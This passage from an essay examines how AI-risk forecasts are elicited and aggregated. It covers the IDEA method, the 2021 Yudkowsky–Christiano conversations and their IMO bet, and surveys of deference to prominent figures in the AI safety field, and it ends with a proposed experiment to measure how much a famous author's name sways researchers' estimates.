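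In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published their general method, which models a whole attack instead of one step. Experts, again using IDEA, give a best estimate and a range for how many criminals would try, how often, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage would follow. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from these estimates to produce a spread of possible losses. A companion paper by Barrett and colleagues applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack, using both human experts and language models playing experts.

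The workload for experts explains some of the models' appeal. SaferAI draws on a scheme for classifying cyberattacks that has 14 categories of tactics. A scenario that used them all would require 51 numbers per round, three for each of 17 items. At five minutes an item, one round would take an expert nearly an hour and a half, before any discussion. Murray and colleagues also mention that few people know both AI and the relevant field.

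Multiplying so many probabilities together can also magnify a shared mistake. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, all five succeed about 3% of the time. If everyone adds ten percentage points to each step because a respected colleague sounded alarmed, the estimate rises to nearly 8%. Mistakes that members make separately would partly cancel out.

### The 2021 conversations

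In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published transcripts of long text-chat conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, including Ngo, Shah and Paul Christiano. Christiano is about as well known in the field as Yudkowsky. The conversations had moderators but no scoring, private estimates or fixed questions, and readers knew who had written each line.

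The transcripts include no systematic before-and-after estimates, so nobody can say how far each speaker's views moved. The main disagreements remained at the end, but the conversations helped readers see where they lay. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, differed over whether AI would improve in sudden jumps or fairly smoothly, and they found it surprisingly hard to name an event in the next few years on which they would bet differently.

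Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed, which was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now be about 67% confident that Yudkowsky had the better view of this question. His figure was also higher than those of the experts (8.6%) and superforecasters (2.3%) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But this is one prediction about mathematics, and it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

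Free conversation let the speakers keep changing the question until they found one they disagreed on. The adversarial collaboration needed a formal procedure and eight weeks to do that. But free conversation did nothing to keep the speakers' fame from influencing outsiders. A reader who ended up agreeing with Yudkowsky may have been persuaded by his argument or by his reputation, and may not know which without an earlier estimate to compare.

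### What the exercises reveal about status

None of these exercises compared a structured group with an ordinary meeting on the same question, and none recorded how far participants' views moved towards those of a particular high-status member.

| Exercise | Could people tell who was speaking? | Estimates before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Mostly usernames | Yes |
| Adversarial collaboration | Probably, on video calls | Yes |
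| LEAP | No discussion | Yes, for people who answered twice |
| March 2025 cyber workshop | Probably, in small spoken groups | Yes |
| 2021 conversations | Yes | No |

The two sides in the tournament did not reach agreement, even though participants used usernames. If deference to known individuals had been all that kept the two sides apart, hiding names should have helped them converge. But participants' views had already been shaped by years of listening to respected colleagues, and using usernames in June could not undo that influence.

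The adversarial collaboration came closest to measuring deference. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. People might follow their peers to fit in, or they might reason that trusted peers would change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but leaves distinguishing the two to future work. Either way, participants who expect to change their views in response to one another are at risk of an information cascade.

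In October 2022 Sam Clarke and a colleague asked readers of two forums popular in the AI safety field whom they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a widely read report on the subject. Yudkowsky, Christiano and two others formed a second tier. The respondents were self-selected, and many may not have been researchers, but their answers support the idea that a few people's estimates spread widely. The answers are also some evidence against the view that Yudkowsky dominates the field's thinking, at least on timing.

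In a 2024 survey, the company AE Studio asked alignment researchers for their own opinions and for guesses at how others in their field would answer. Some of the guesses were far off. Like the worried forecasters' overestimates in the tournament, these errors show that people can misjudge a consensus before they decide whether to defer to it.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* contain stronger language but no measurements. Alex Turner complained about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and Daniel Filan disliked hearing newcomers ask for the community-approved way to do things. Jamie Bernardi thought the concentration of influence was more worrying now that the field has a say in government policy.

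An experiment could measure the effect directly by sending the same memo on AI strategy to two randomly chosen groups of researchers, with a famous author's name on only one group's copies, as Huber's team did with its finance paper. Suppose the name shifts estimates by five percentage points, and researchers' estimates typically differ from their average by 15. An 80% chance of detecting that shift would require about 144 people in each group, which together would be more than a quarter of the field's full-time staff in 2025.

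The organiser could need far fewer participants by first asking each person for a private estimate and then measuring how much it changes. If those changes typically vary by seven points instead of 15, about 32 people in each group would be enough. A large conference session could supply them in half an hour, provided the famous author agreed to lend their name and someone debriefed the participants afterwards.
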